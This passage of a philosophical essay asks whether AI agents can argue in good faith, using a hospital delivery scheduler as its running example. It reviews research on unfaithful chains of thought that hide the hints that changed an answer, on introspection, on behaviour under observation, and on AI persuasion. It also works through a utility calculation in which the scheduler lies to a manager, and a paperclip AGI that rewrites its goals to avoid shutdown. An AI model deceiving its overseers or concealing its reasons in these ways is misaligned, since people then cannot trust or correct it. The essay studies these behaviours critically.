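| She points out that the count is from Sunday evening and that the ward used 15 bags on Monday | Enough saline, 40 bags in stock | No |
| The scheduler withdraws both claims and promises a new count | Getting a new count | It no longer makes the claim |

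After her second move, the scheduler is still committed to a claim it is no longer entitled to, so it has to find another reason or withdraw the claim. The claim may still be true, for example if the porters brought more bags on Monday night. A pharmacist who knew about the delivery would agree that the ward has enough saline, but deny that Sunday's count entitled the scheduler to say so. Each participant keeps her own scoreboard, and the entries can differ.

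Withdrawing the claim also affects everyone who relied on it. If a porter relied on the scheduler when he told the pharmacy that the ward needs nothing before Thursday, he has lost his entitlement to the claim too, and he doesn't know it. A scheduler that recorded who had heard the claim could tell him it had been withdrawn.

It could also have claimed less. Sunday's count entitled it to say only that the ward had 40 bags on Sunday. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's terms to describe this fault in language models. When a statement is stronger than the speaker's entitlement, readers use it as a premise for further conclusions, and nobody holds the speaker responsible for those conclusions.

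By asking "How do you know?", the manager withheld her agreement without making a claim of her own. Without that question, she could only have accepted the scheduler's claim or asserted something against it, and at that point she had no evidence of a shortage. Brandom's simplest version of the game contains only assertions and inferences, but Millson argues in *How to Ask a Question in the Space of Reasons* that agents who can assert also need to be able to ask questions.

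The game also depends on who may ask for reasons. Kibble observes that Brandom seems to assume that participants give each other the same right to be heard and to raise questions. If a scheduler answered the manager's challenges but ignored the porter's, its scoreboard would be orderly but would omit the porter's objections.

### Stores, messages and attacks

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin turned part of this exchange of reasons into explicit rules in his book *Fallacies* (1970). Each participant in a dialogue has a commitment store, a public list of statements. Hamblin was clear that the list need not match what anyone believes. Asserting a statement adds it to the speaker's store, and also to the hearer's unless she objects or asks why. A participant who has to answer "Why?" can withdraw the statement, deny it, or offer other statements that support it.

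A program can follow these rules easily, since it only has to add and delete entries. But a store of this kind does not record entitlement, which Kibble counts among Brandom's additions. The program would add the manager's remark about Sunday to the lists as another statement, and nothing there would show that the scheduler's claim had lost its support.

Singh applied the idea of public commitments to software. FIPA defines its messages by what the sender believes and intends, which another program cannot check. Singh wanted definitions that didn't require attributing mental states to software, and he gave them for informing, requesting, promising, permitting, forbidding and declaring. His messages carry counterparts of Habermas's three validity claims.

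Kibble objected that Singh provided no message for challenging a claim. In the saline conversation, the scheduler could make its first move, but the manager couldn't ask how the scheduler knows. The objection is fair, though it seems easier to meet than Kibble's objections to belief-desire-intention agents. Singh's commitments are already public, so a designer could add Hamblin's "Why?" and the permitted answers to it.

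Neither scheme determines who is right once several arguments have been made. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to do this. His argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others, and leaves out their content. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A cautious reasoner should accept the set found by starting with the empty set, adding every argument that the current set defends, and repeating until nothing changes.

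Suppose the scheduler doesn't withdraw, but looks in the porters' log and finds an entry for Monday night. There are now three arguments:

- A: The ward has enough saline, because the count shows 40 bags.
- B: The count is from Sunday, and after Monday's use only 25 bags are left.
- C: The porters brought 20 more bags on Monday night.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Let F(S) be the set of arguments that S defends:

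F(∅) = {C}

F({C}) = {A, C}

F({A, C}) = {A, C}

Nothing attacks C, so the empty set defends it. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so A is reinstated. The process stops there, with A and C accepted and B rejected. Without the log entry, the same procedure would have accepted B and rejected A.

Now suppose the ward's records show that no saline arrived on Monday, and the manager adds this to B. B and C then attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, and the empty set attacks nothing, so F(∅) = ∅ and the cautious reasoner accepts none. A bolder reasoner could accept either {A, C} or {B}, since each set defends itself. Because the arguments alone don't settle which set to accept, the scheduler should check the shelf.

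Ignoring the content of arguments makes the calculation simple, but it can restore an argument that nobody should still use. In the first version, A is accepted again although it still rests on a two-day-old count. The sound argument is a new one, that 40 − 15 + 20 leaves 45 bags and the ward needs 30. The framework also has no place for "How do you know?", because a question doesn't attack any argument. A working agent would therefore need both dialogue rules like Hamblin's to determine who owes an answer and a method like Dung's to determine which answers to accept.

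### Language models and the score

These systems take arguments as input, and until recently somebody had to write them in a formal language. A language model can take "That's Sunday's count" from an ordinary conversation and identify the claim it undermines. A designer could then keep the scoreboard in a separate program.

Whether the model itself keeps score is disputed. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models produce candidate moves and that only people determine whether those moves are in order. On this view, the manager would record what the scheduler had committed itself to, but the scheduler would keep no such record.

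Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, find more of Brandom's game in these models. They interpret the low ratings that people give some replies during training as sanctions, like those a community uses to enforce its norms. But a low rating applies to a type of reply, is given months before the conversation, and may reflect tone or length. The manager, by contrast, challenges one claim on a stated ground, and the scheduler can meet the challenge. Another difficulty, which Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge, is that Brandom insists on the difference between what speakers do and what they ought to do. They suggest that one can describe a single practice as a norm from the inside and as a disposition from the outside.

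### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

A language model can nearly always answer "Why?". It may also write out its reasoning before it answers, in a text that researchers call a chain of thought. If the scheduler says it chose Thursday because of the stock count, but it was following the manager's hint that she would like Thursday, she can show that the count is wrong without changing the scheduler's choice. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what influenced the answer.

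Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that chains of thought can fail this test, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They put misleading cues into prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, and models followed the cues without mentioning them in their reasoning.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied a similar test to models trained to reason at length. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of a faithful one. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

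Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that contained one. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. So models that reason in text need not have rates as low as those of 2025.

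How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged sycophancy hints, which suggest agreeing with the user, only 53.9% of the time. The scheduler would make the same omission if it deferred to the manager's wish and then cited the stock as its reason.

Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress the acknowledgment in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, the manager would usually not learn about the hint from the answer.

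All these percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. In separate work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases using three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a model writes "the user suggests C" and then argues for C on other grounds, two reasonable judges could disagree about whether it has acknowledged the hint.

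Models may also report some influences more often than others. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If the scheduler did the same, a manager who saw only the influences it reported would overestimate how much it disclosed.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested the chain of thought more directly. They cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is corrupted, it was not relying on that reasoning. They found that the answers depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

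A probe, a simple program trained to read a model's internal activity, can reveal an influence before the model has written anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) found that probes applied at this point predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as another language model did after reading the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate than that reader. This suggests that the hint's effect is often under way before the reasons appear. It doesn't prove that the answer is already fixed, since one can often predict a decision that still depends on later deliberation.

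Unfaithful reasoning can still be good reasoning. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a picture and prove it afterwards, and the proof entitles her to the theorem although it isn't what convinced her. By Brandom's rules, a current count of 45 bags would likewise entitle the scheduler to its claim, whatever caused it to make that claim. But the manager can't change the scheduler's decision by refuting a reason that didn't produce it, and she can't use that reason to predict what the scheduler will do next week, when the count is low but she again sounds keen on Thursday.

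### What a model can report about itself

To give its real reasons, an agent needs some access to its internal processes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models have any. A model's report about its internal state is hard to check if nobody knows what that state is, so Lindsey introduced a known state into the model.

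He recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters, subtracted its activity for a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's activity during another conversation. There he told the model that somebody might have injected a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed it.

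Lindsey set four conditions for calling such a report introspective:

- The report is accurate.
- It would have been different if the internal state had been different.
- The model doesn't get it by reading its own earlier output.
- The model registers the state as a state of its own before describing it.

The last condition excludes a model that, when asked what it is thinking about, says "love" only because somebody has made that word more likely. Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence that this condition is met.

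Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best layer and strength. They almost never claimed to notice an injection when there was none. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that they may have invented the other details they gave, such as that a thought felt "overly intense".

Another of his experiments bears more directly on answerability. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that reply, it accepted the word as intended. So the model used some trace of its earlier state to judge whether the words were its own, and someone who altered that trace could make it accept words it hadn't chosen.

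Other researchers have repeated the main result and questioned what it means. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Vogel replicated the detection in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Godet found detection above chance in a task without yes-or-no answers, and a tendency for injections to make a model say "yes" to any question wouldn't explain that result. Lederman and Mahowald examined another explanation, in which the injection makes the text of the conversation look improbable to the model, and the model reports that something is odd. Detecting an oddity would be a much more limited ability than observing one's own thoughts.

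Rivera and Africa used training to raise detection substantially, to as much as 95.5%, and identification of concepts that were not in the training to 71.2%, without false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* treats this as evidence that models have more of this ability than they normally show. But training can also create an ability, so the result is stronger evidence about what models can learn than about what they could already do.

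Detecting injected concepts, even perfectly, is not enough to explain a decision. The scheduler would have to report that the stock count influenced its decision and the manager's tone did not, which is a claim about causes. Lindsey's experiments concern only whether a concept is present.

### Speaking under observation

An agent might also give different accounts depending on who is listening. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, looked for something like this in 100 debates. In each, four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for ten rounds about whether AI is conscious. The instructions differed only in their description of observers. The researchers mainly measured how much vocabulary grew from the first round to the last, defining vocabulary as the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

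| What the instructions said | Growth in vocabulary | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being evaluated, by unnamed observers | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are the audience but are not evaluating you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

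Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that the model adapts its language to observation, and that human observers affect it more than automated ones. The figures give little support for these conclusions. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the first and last rows differ significantly in vocabulary, so the study found no reliable difference between watched and unwatched debates. The AI auditor's row doesn't differ significantly from any other. The paper also describes that condition inconsistently, in one place as an AI auditor and in another as a reworded statement that nobody is watching.

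The clearest result is that messages were about 3% longer for an audience. A repetition of the study gave almost the same averages, and three of the four conditions matched to a tenth of a percentage point. The debates vary so much that two independent runs of 20 debates would usually differ by one or two points, so the repetition needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call the adaptation "functional strategic action", after Habermas. But a person may choose her words more carefully before an audience and still mean what she says. In their reading of the transcripts, the copies defended the same positions with equal sophistication whether or not the instructions mentioned observers. A model that gave the auditor one reason for Thursday and the manager another would be evidence of strategic action.

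### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they did something. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers picked what they thought was the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but said they chose it for its quality. No one mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that position had any effect when the researchers suggested it. Turpin and colleagues did something similar with language models.

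In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then sometimes handed them the other photograph by sleight of hand and asked for their reasons. Most people didn't notice the swap, and explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected.

So accurate knowledge of one's own motives can't be a condition for taking part in an exchange of reasons, because people would fail to meet it. Still, the comparison with people doesn't entirely excuse the models. When a person gives a reason, others remember it and can hold her to it later. If the manager says she refused Thursday because of the inspectors, a colleague can ask next month why she is refusing a Thursday without inspectors. She may then accept that Thursday to be consistent, so a reason that didn't produce her first decision determines her second.

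A language model that begins each conversation afresh is under no such pressure. A designer can supply some by keeping the scheduler's stated reasons in a commitment store and checking later plans against them. He can also test whether a stated reason affects the decision by refuting it and seeing whether the decision changes. If the manager disproves the count and the scheduler still chooses Thursday, giving a new reason each time one is refuted, its stated reasons don't determine its choice. But a sycophantic scheduler would change its decision whenever the manager seemed displeased, so the designer also needs to test whether it keeps to its claim when the objection is empty.

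## Whether a utility maximiser can argue in good faith

An agent that records its claims and answers every challenge still has to choose what to claim. If it maximises expected utility, it may choose a false claim over a true one.

### The price of a lie

So far, a shortage has counted as −50 for the scheduler, which is the full harm to the ward. Suppose instead that the scheduler works for a delivery company, which bears only 5 of that 50, by paying a small refund. A saved trip is still worth 10, and the credence that the stock will last is again 0.6.

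EU(Thursday) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 6 − 2 = +4

For the ward and the company together, Thursday is still worth −14. The manager makes the final decision and wants Wednesday. If the scheduler tells her the truth, she keeps Wednesday and the scheduler gets 0. If it falsely tells her that no van runs on Wednesday, she accepts Thursday and the scheduler gets 4.

All four capacities help it to lie. It needs a model of her mind to see that she doesn't know the van timetable, and simulation to foresee that she will give in. It has to word the lie plausibly, and to have a story about a repair ready in case she asks why. (Cicero misled its allies with the same equipment, and its designers had wanted it to be honest.)

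A designer could add a penalty for lying. Say the scheduler loses 20 if the manager catches it lying, and she catches one lie in ten. The lie is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, so the scheduler still tells it. If she catches one in four, the lie is worth 4 − 5 = −1 and the scheduler tells the truth. But if fuel prices rise and a saved trip is worth 15, the lie is worth 9 − 2 − 5 = 2 and the scheduler lies again. The penalty changes how much a lie must gain before the scheduler tells it, but the scheduler still speaks in order to bring about Thursday. The penalty also gives it a reason to lie more skilfully, because lowering her chance of catching a lie from one in four to one in ten is worth 3.

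A very large penalty for every lie, caught or not, would stop the scheduler from telling this one. But it could still say, truthfully, that the van broke down last Wednesday and let her draw the wrong conclusion.

Making the scheduler bear the whole loss removes its motive to deceive in this case, but shared interests remove that motive only if the scheduler and the manager also share their beliefs. For example, after a "full" sensor reading, Thursday is worth 2.3 to the scheduler even with a shortage at −50. If the manager distrusts the sensor and insists on Wednesday, the scheduler would gain 2.3 by lying.

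### A disposition to be honest

One reply is that a stable disposition to honesty is enough. The manager wants to know whether a porter will tell her the truth about Wednesday, not whether he is honest from principle, habit or fear of dismissal.

A utility maximiser might even have reason to give itself such a disposition. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an artificial general intelligence that wants only paperclips and whose programmers may switch it off. It considers promising to respect their welfare, but sees that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give their desires as much weight as paperclips. This serves its old function, because it survives to make more paperclips. Afterwards it treats the programmers well because it wants to,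 even when it is strong enough to do without them.

The story works only if the agent cares how others will treat it and they can observe at least part of its utility function. The agent refrains from pretending only because it would probably get caught, so if others couldn't observe any of its utility function, pretending would be easier.

The reply seems right for plain reports of fact. If the scheduler has bound itself to say only what it believes and never to mislead, the manager can rely on it, whatever its reasons. But arguing in good faith also requires a willingness to yield to the better argument, which an honest scheduler may lack. It could tell her that the porters' night shifts have no weight in its utility function, and that no objection of hers will change this. That willingness is harder to build than honesty, because the designer has to specify what makes an argument better,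 whereas honesty only requires the agent's statements to match its beliefs.

### What a biased speaker can convey

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker who has no such disposition and faces no penalty. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot check.

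Suppose the scheduler knows the best share of the load for the ward to postpone. Call this share θ. The manager considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She decides what share to postpone, and her loss is the squared distance between her decision and θ. The scheduler would like her to postpone 0.1 more than θ, so its loss is the squared distance between her decision and θ + 0.1. Both know about this bias.

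The scheduler cannot credibly report θ exactly. If she believed its figures, it would add 0.1 to each. She would then subtract 0.1, it would add 0.2, and so on. It can still credibly give a vaguer report, saying "a little" if θ is below 0.3 and "a lot" if it is above. On hearing "a little" she postpones 0.15, the average of the values below 0.3, and on hearing "a lot" she postpones 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the scheduler wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either decision, so it has no preference between the two messages. Below 0.3 it prefers the result of saying "a little", and above 0.3 the result of saying "a lot", so it has no reason to lie.

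A third message would spoil this. For the scheduler to have no reason to lie at any boundary, each range must be longer than the one before by four times the bias b, here 0.4. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the scale. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long. In general, N different messages can carry information only if

N(N − 1) < 1 / (2b)

| Bias | Most messages that can carry information |
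|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | none |

With two messages, the manager's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if they don't talk, and the scheduler's is 0.041. If the scheduler could visibly bind itself to report θ exactly, the manager's loss would be 0 and the scheduler's would fall to 0.010. Being free to lie therefore makes the scheduler worse off, and it would have good reason to give up that freedom, as the agent in the paperclip story does.

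The result holds for claims that the listener has to take on trust, but the listener can often check the reasons given for a claim. If the scheduler says that there are thirty boxes in the treatment-room cupboard, the manager can open the cupboard and count them, and it doesn't matter whose interests the scheduler serves. So people with opposed interests can learn from each other's arguments if they check them.

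### What persuades people

People seem to do little effective checking when they talk with language models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. The researchers chose the position the model had to argue for, and compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group.

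The most effective of eight instructions on how to persuade was to supply facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. But it also made the models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In one of the studies, the figures for GPT-4.5 were 56% and 70%.

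One method in these experiments works much like the scheduler's planning loop. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. In open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The system gave accuracy no weight of its own when choosing a reply.

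The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards treating inaccuracy as a by-product of packing a conversation with claims. In the conditions they estimated to be the most persuasive, models made 22 claims per conversation and about 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The scheduler lies, knowing that the van runs on Wednesday, whereas these models may only have been careless about what was true.

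The experiments are weaker evidence that modelling the listener's mind helps a persuader. Giving the models personal information about participants increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that the evidence on this conflicts, and cites work by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

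In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared models with skilled people who could win cash prizes. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

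Much of the advantage came from volume. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did only as well as debaters who had practised against them. The models also made fewer claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate. At 37 claims in a conversation of typical length, a new claim comes about every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check while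 also replying.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. Some models were also more accurate than the human persuaders, so a persuasive model need not be misleading.

Even an entirely accurate model would have been acting strategically in these experiments, because the researchers had fixed its position in advance and no objection from a participant could have changed it. But the participants may well have been weighing reasons, and some of them will have learned something true.

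### Whether strategic speech depends on honest speech

The lie about the van works because the manager takes "no van runs on Wednesday" as an ordinary assertion, one that the scheduler vouches for and could back up. If she took the scheduler's statements only as attempts to influence her, she would ignore this one.

Habermas argues from such cases that speech aimed at understanding is the original use of language and that strategic speech depends on it. The dependence is one-way. The scheduler can get Thursday by lying only if the manager accepts its assertion, but a speaker can make an assertion, and a hearer can accept it, without either of them aiming at any further effect.

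The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Habermas adapts Austin's terms so that the act performed in saying something already aims at agreement, while the effects of saying it count as strategic action, so his argument nearly assumes its conclusion. Steinhoff rejects all of Habermas's arguments on this point and holds that the reduction works the other way, with communicative rationality as a form of instrumental rationality. On that view, an honest talk with the manager is one more means to an end. Heath defends Habermas's thesis differently, arguing that instrumental and strategic action cannot account for the use of language at all.

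The cheap-talk model gives Heath's side some support. It shows how much the scheduler can convey, but not why "a little" means a little. The calculation would be the same if the scheduler said "blue" and "green" instead. The model also allows an outcome in which the manager ignores every message and the scheduler therefore says nothing useful. Preferences alone don't determine which of these outcomes occurs, but in practice a shared language does.

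Misyak's experiment, in which strangers gave a token a new meaning on the spot, could support the other side. But Chater explains this by virtual bargaining, and it is unclear whether such reasoning counts as purely instrumental, so the dispute looks unresolved.

If Habermas and Heath are right, a community whose members all spoke strategically all the time could not have a language. But a single agent among mostly honest speakers could still speak strategically in every conversation, because the others' honesty would sustain the language it uses. The thesis therefore gives the scheduler no reason to be honest, though it does give the hospital a reason to limit how many such agents it lets in.

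### Whether arguing commits an agent to moral norms

Habermas and his colleague Karl-Otto Apel looked for such a reason in the practice of arguing. They held that anyone who argues has already accepted certain norms and cannot deny them without a performative contradiction, which is a conflict between what a speaker says and what she must presuppose to say it. The standard example is "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together. Likewise, a person who argues that reasons should never convince anyone contradicts herself by offering reasons for that view.

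Habermas uses this test to find the rules of discourse, his word for argument that aims at an agreement based on reasons. Everyone able to speak and act may take part. Participants may question or introduce any assertion and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* adds a rule from Habermas's later work that participants must mean what they say.

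Apel and Habermas disagreed about how much the test proves. Apel thought it gives some norms an ultimate justification. A norm has one if arguing against it leads to a performative contradiction and any attempt to deduce it would have to assume it. Habermas came to think that the test only identifies the rules and that no moral norms follow directly from them.

Kettner (2017), in *Argumentative Discourse*, defends a version of Apel's argument. He holds that an exchange is an argument only if it aims to reach a consensus, based on reasons, about conflicting claims. Anyone who disputes this has to argue against it, and so adopts the same aim. Bribery, censorship and social pressure can also produce agreement, but they don't settle who was right.

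The scheduler can lie without contradicting itself. It would undo its own assertion if it said, "No van runs on Wednesday, and I don't believe that," but it says only the first half. It can even agree that arguers ought to be sincere, since its lie works better if the manager thinks so too. The argument shows that the scheduler only appears to be arguing in Kettner's sense, but not that it ought to start doing so. Kettner himself lists fighting, insulting and keeping the upper hand among the purposes for which people use argumentation.

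Arguing sincerely also doesn't guarantee acting on the outcome. Suppose the scheduler does argue sincerely about Thursday. It listens to the porter, loses the argument, admits this and sends the van on Thursday anyway, without having broken any rule of the discussion. Kettner allows for this when he distinguishes a thin morality within discourse from a wider moral stance that the thin one doesn't imply.

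Habermas gives another argument that people cannot permanently avoid communicative action. He claims that in modern societies nothing can replace language for coordinating action and passing on a shared culture. People therefore have to speak, and in speaking they have to raise validity claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this necessity weak because it rests on contingent facts about how people live.

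Those facts may not hold for an artificial agent. Nobody has to raise it in a culture, and it can deal with other programs through fixed protocols. If the programs can inspect one another's utility functions, they may not need to assert anything. The agent could also deal with people without giving them reasons. Habermas himself holds that money and administrative power coordinate much of modern life without anybody reaching an understanding. A scheduler could put a price on Wednesday deliveries and let each ward decide whether to pay, without justifying anything to a manager.

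Learning from text by people who did argue with one another doesn't make a language model an exception, because its dependence on what people have already written doesn't oblige it to argue as they did. The scheduler depends on people too, because a hospital that catches it lying may stop using it. That is a good reason to be honest, but it is instrumental, and a large enough gain from lying could outweigh it.

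### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason not to count on a sufficiently intelligent agent to see for itself that it ought to argue in good faith. In the wording that Miller and colleagues quote, the thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal serves some other goal.

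Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues against relying on the thesis, starting with Bostrom's own example of a machine that maximises paperclips. Programmers can't settle in advance every question about what counts as a paperclip, such as whether a staple does, or a clip 20 nanometres long that could never hold any paper. The machine would therefore have to learn what its final goal is.

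This raises a dilemma, which Petersen traces to Hume. If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard was its final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen's solution is for the machine to seek coherence among all its beliefs and aims, a standard substantial enough to guide its reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

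Petersen then argues that coherence reaches beyond the individual. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Hortense books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. An agent has to cooperate with its future selves to avoid such conflicts. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor with the same goal. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line looking backwards either, so the machine would take account of what its designers wanted, then of what other people want, and would end up looking for coherence among everybody's goals. He thinks this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

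Petersen estimates about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical. He concedes that his argument doesn't apply to a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly.

Its weakest step seems to be the one from learning about people's goals to sharing them. The scheduler may need to know what the pharmacy intended to work out what "enough stock" means, but it would be using those intentions as evidence about its own goal. It would have no reason to adopt the porters' wish for a night's sleep unless that turned out to be part of what the goal meant. Coherence doesn't guarantee decency either. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

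*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) defends the orthogonality thesis against two related arguments. One is that high intelligence brings skill in moral reasoning, which in turn leads to good goals. Dung replies, in his own summary of the paper, that a superintelligence may know what is right and be able to rethink its goals, yet have no reason to change them. If its final goal has nothing to do with morality, that goal will usually give it a reason not to change, just as the scheduler's utilities gave it a reason not to treat a shortage as −100.

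The other argument combines two metaethical views, that there are objective moral facts and that judging something to be right necessarily motivates a person to do it. A superintelligence would then discover the moral facts and act on them. Dung answers that the argument rests on a misunderstanding of what the second view implies. He adds that current machine learning methods, especially reinforcement learning, give some tentative support to the orthogonality thesis.

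Dung's first reply assumes that the agent has already settled on a final goal, while Petersen is concerned with an agent that is still finding out what its goal is, so both could be right about different agents. A scheduler that has fixed the utility of a shortage at −50 fits Dung's description, while one that is still learning what the hospital wants fits Petersen's. The second scheduler has reason to listen when the manager argues about its goal, but less so as it becomes more certain of what the hospital wants.

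Miller and colleagues also qualify the orthogonality thesis by separating a strong version from a weak one. The strong version holds that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, and the weak version holds that each such pair is possible in at least one environment. They reject the strong version because an intelligent agent may change its own goals to win the trust of powerful neighbours who can see them. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it has no such incentive, so an agent that becomes trustworthy in this way has to do so while it still needs other people.

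### Making communicative rationality the objective

If neither speech nor intelligence guarantees good faith, designers will have to build it in. *A Habermasian Framework for AI Superalignment*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes making communicative rationality the main objective for advanced systems. Under this proposal, a system should make only decisions it could justify to everyone affected in a fair and inclusive dialogue.

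The draft suggests training the system on procedural rules derived from Habermas and giving it several internal agents that debate each decision from different points of view. Another component would detect manipulation, and auditors would apply measures such as an "Argumentative Integrity Score" and a "Perspective Inclusion Index". The scheduler, for example, would simulate a debate among a manager, a porter and a pharmacist before settling on Thursday.

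The proposal has one clear advantage over a fixed utility function. It requires the scheduler to answer the objections of everyone affected, so the scheduler must answer the complaint about the porters' night shifts even if nobody thought of night shifts when designing the rule.

The draft is much less convincing as engineering. It gives no formula for its scores and leaves open how to detect strategic behaviour, which is most of the problem. One commenter thought it might be too abstract. The scores would also reintroduce the problem with penalties for lying. A system trained to maximise an Argumentative Integrity Score learns to produce whatever the scorer rates as good argument, much as the reward model in the persuasion experiments favoured whatever it predicted would change minds.

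An internal debate also can't replace a real one, because the simulated manager can raise only the objections that the scheduler already expects. If the scheduler doesn't know that the ward next door lends supplies, the simulated manager can't bring it up. Under Habermas's discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse, and those people often know things that a simulation of them leaves out.

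Habermas's ideas may be more useful for testing an agent than for training it. On his account, covert strategic speech stops working once the speaker declares its aim. A tester could tell half of a group of managers what the scheduler stands to gain from Thursday and see whether its arguments still convince them. The test would have to use arguments that the managers can check, because they would sensibly discount any others even from an honest speaker. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive, but the test would need to disclose what the writer wants, and such a label only identifies the writer.

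## Whether present language models count as participants

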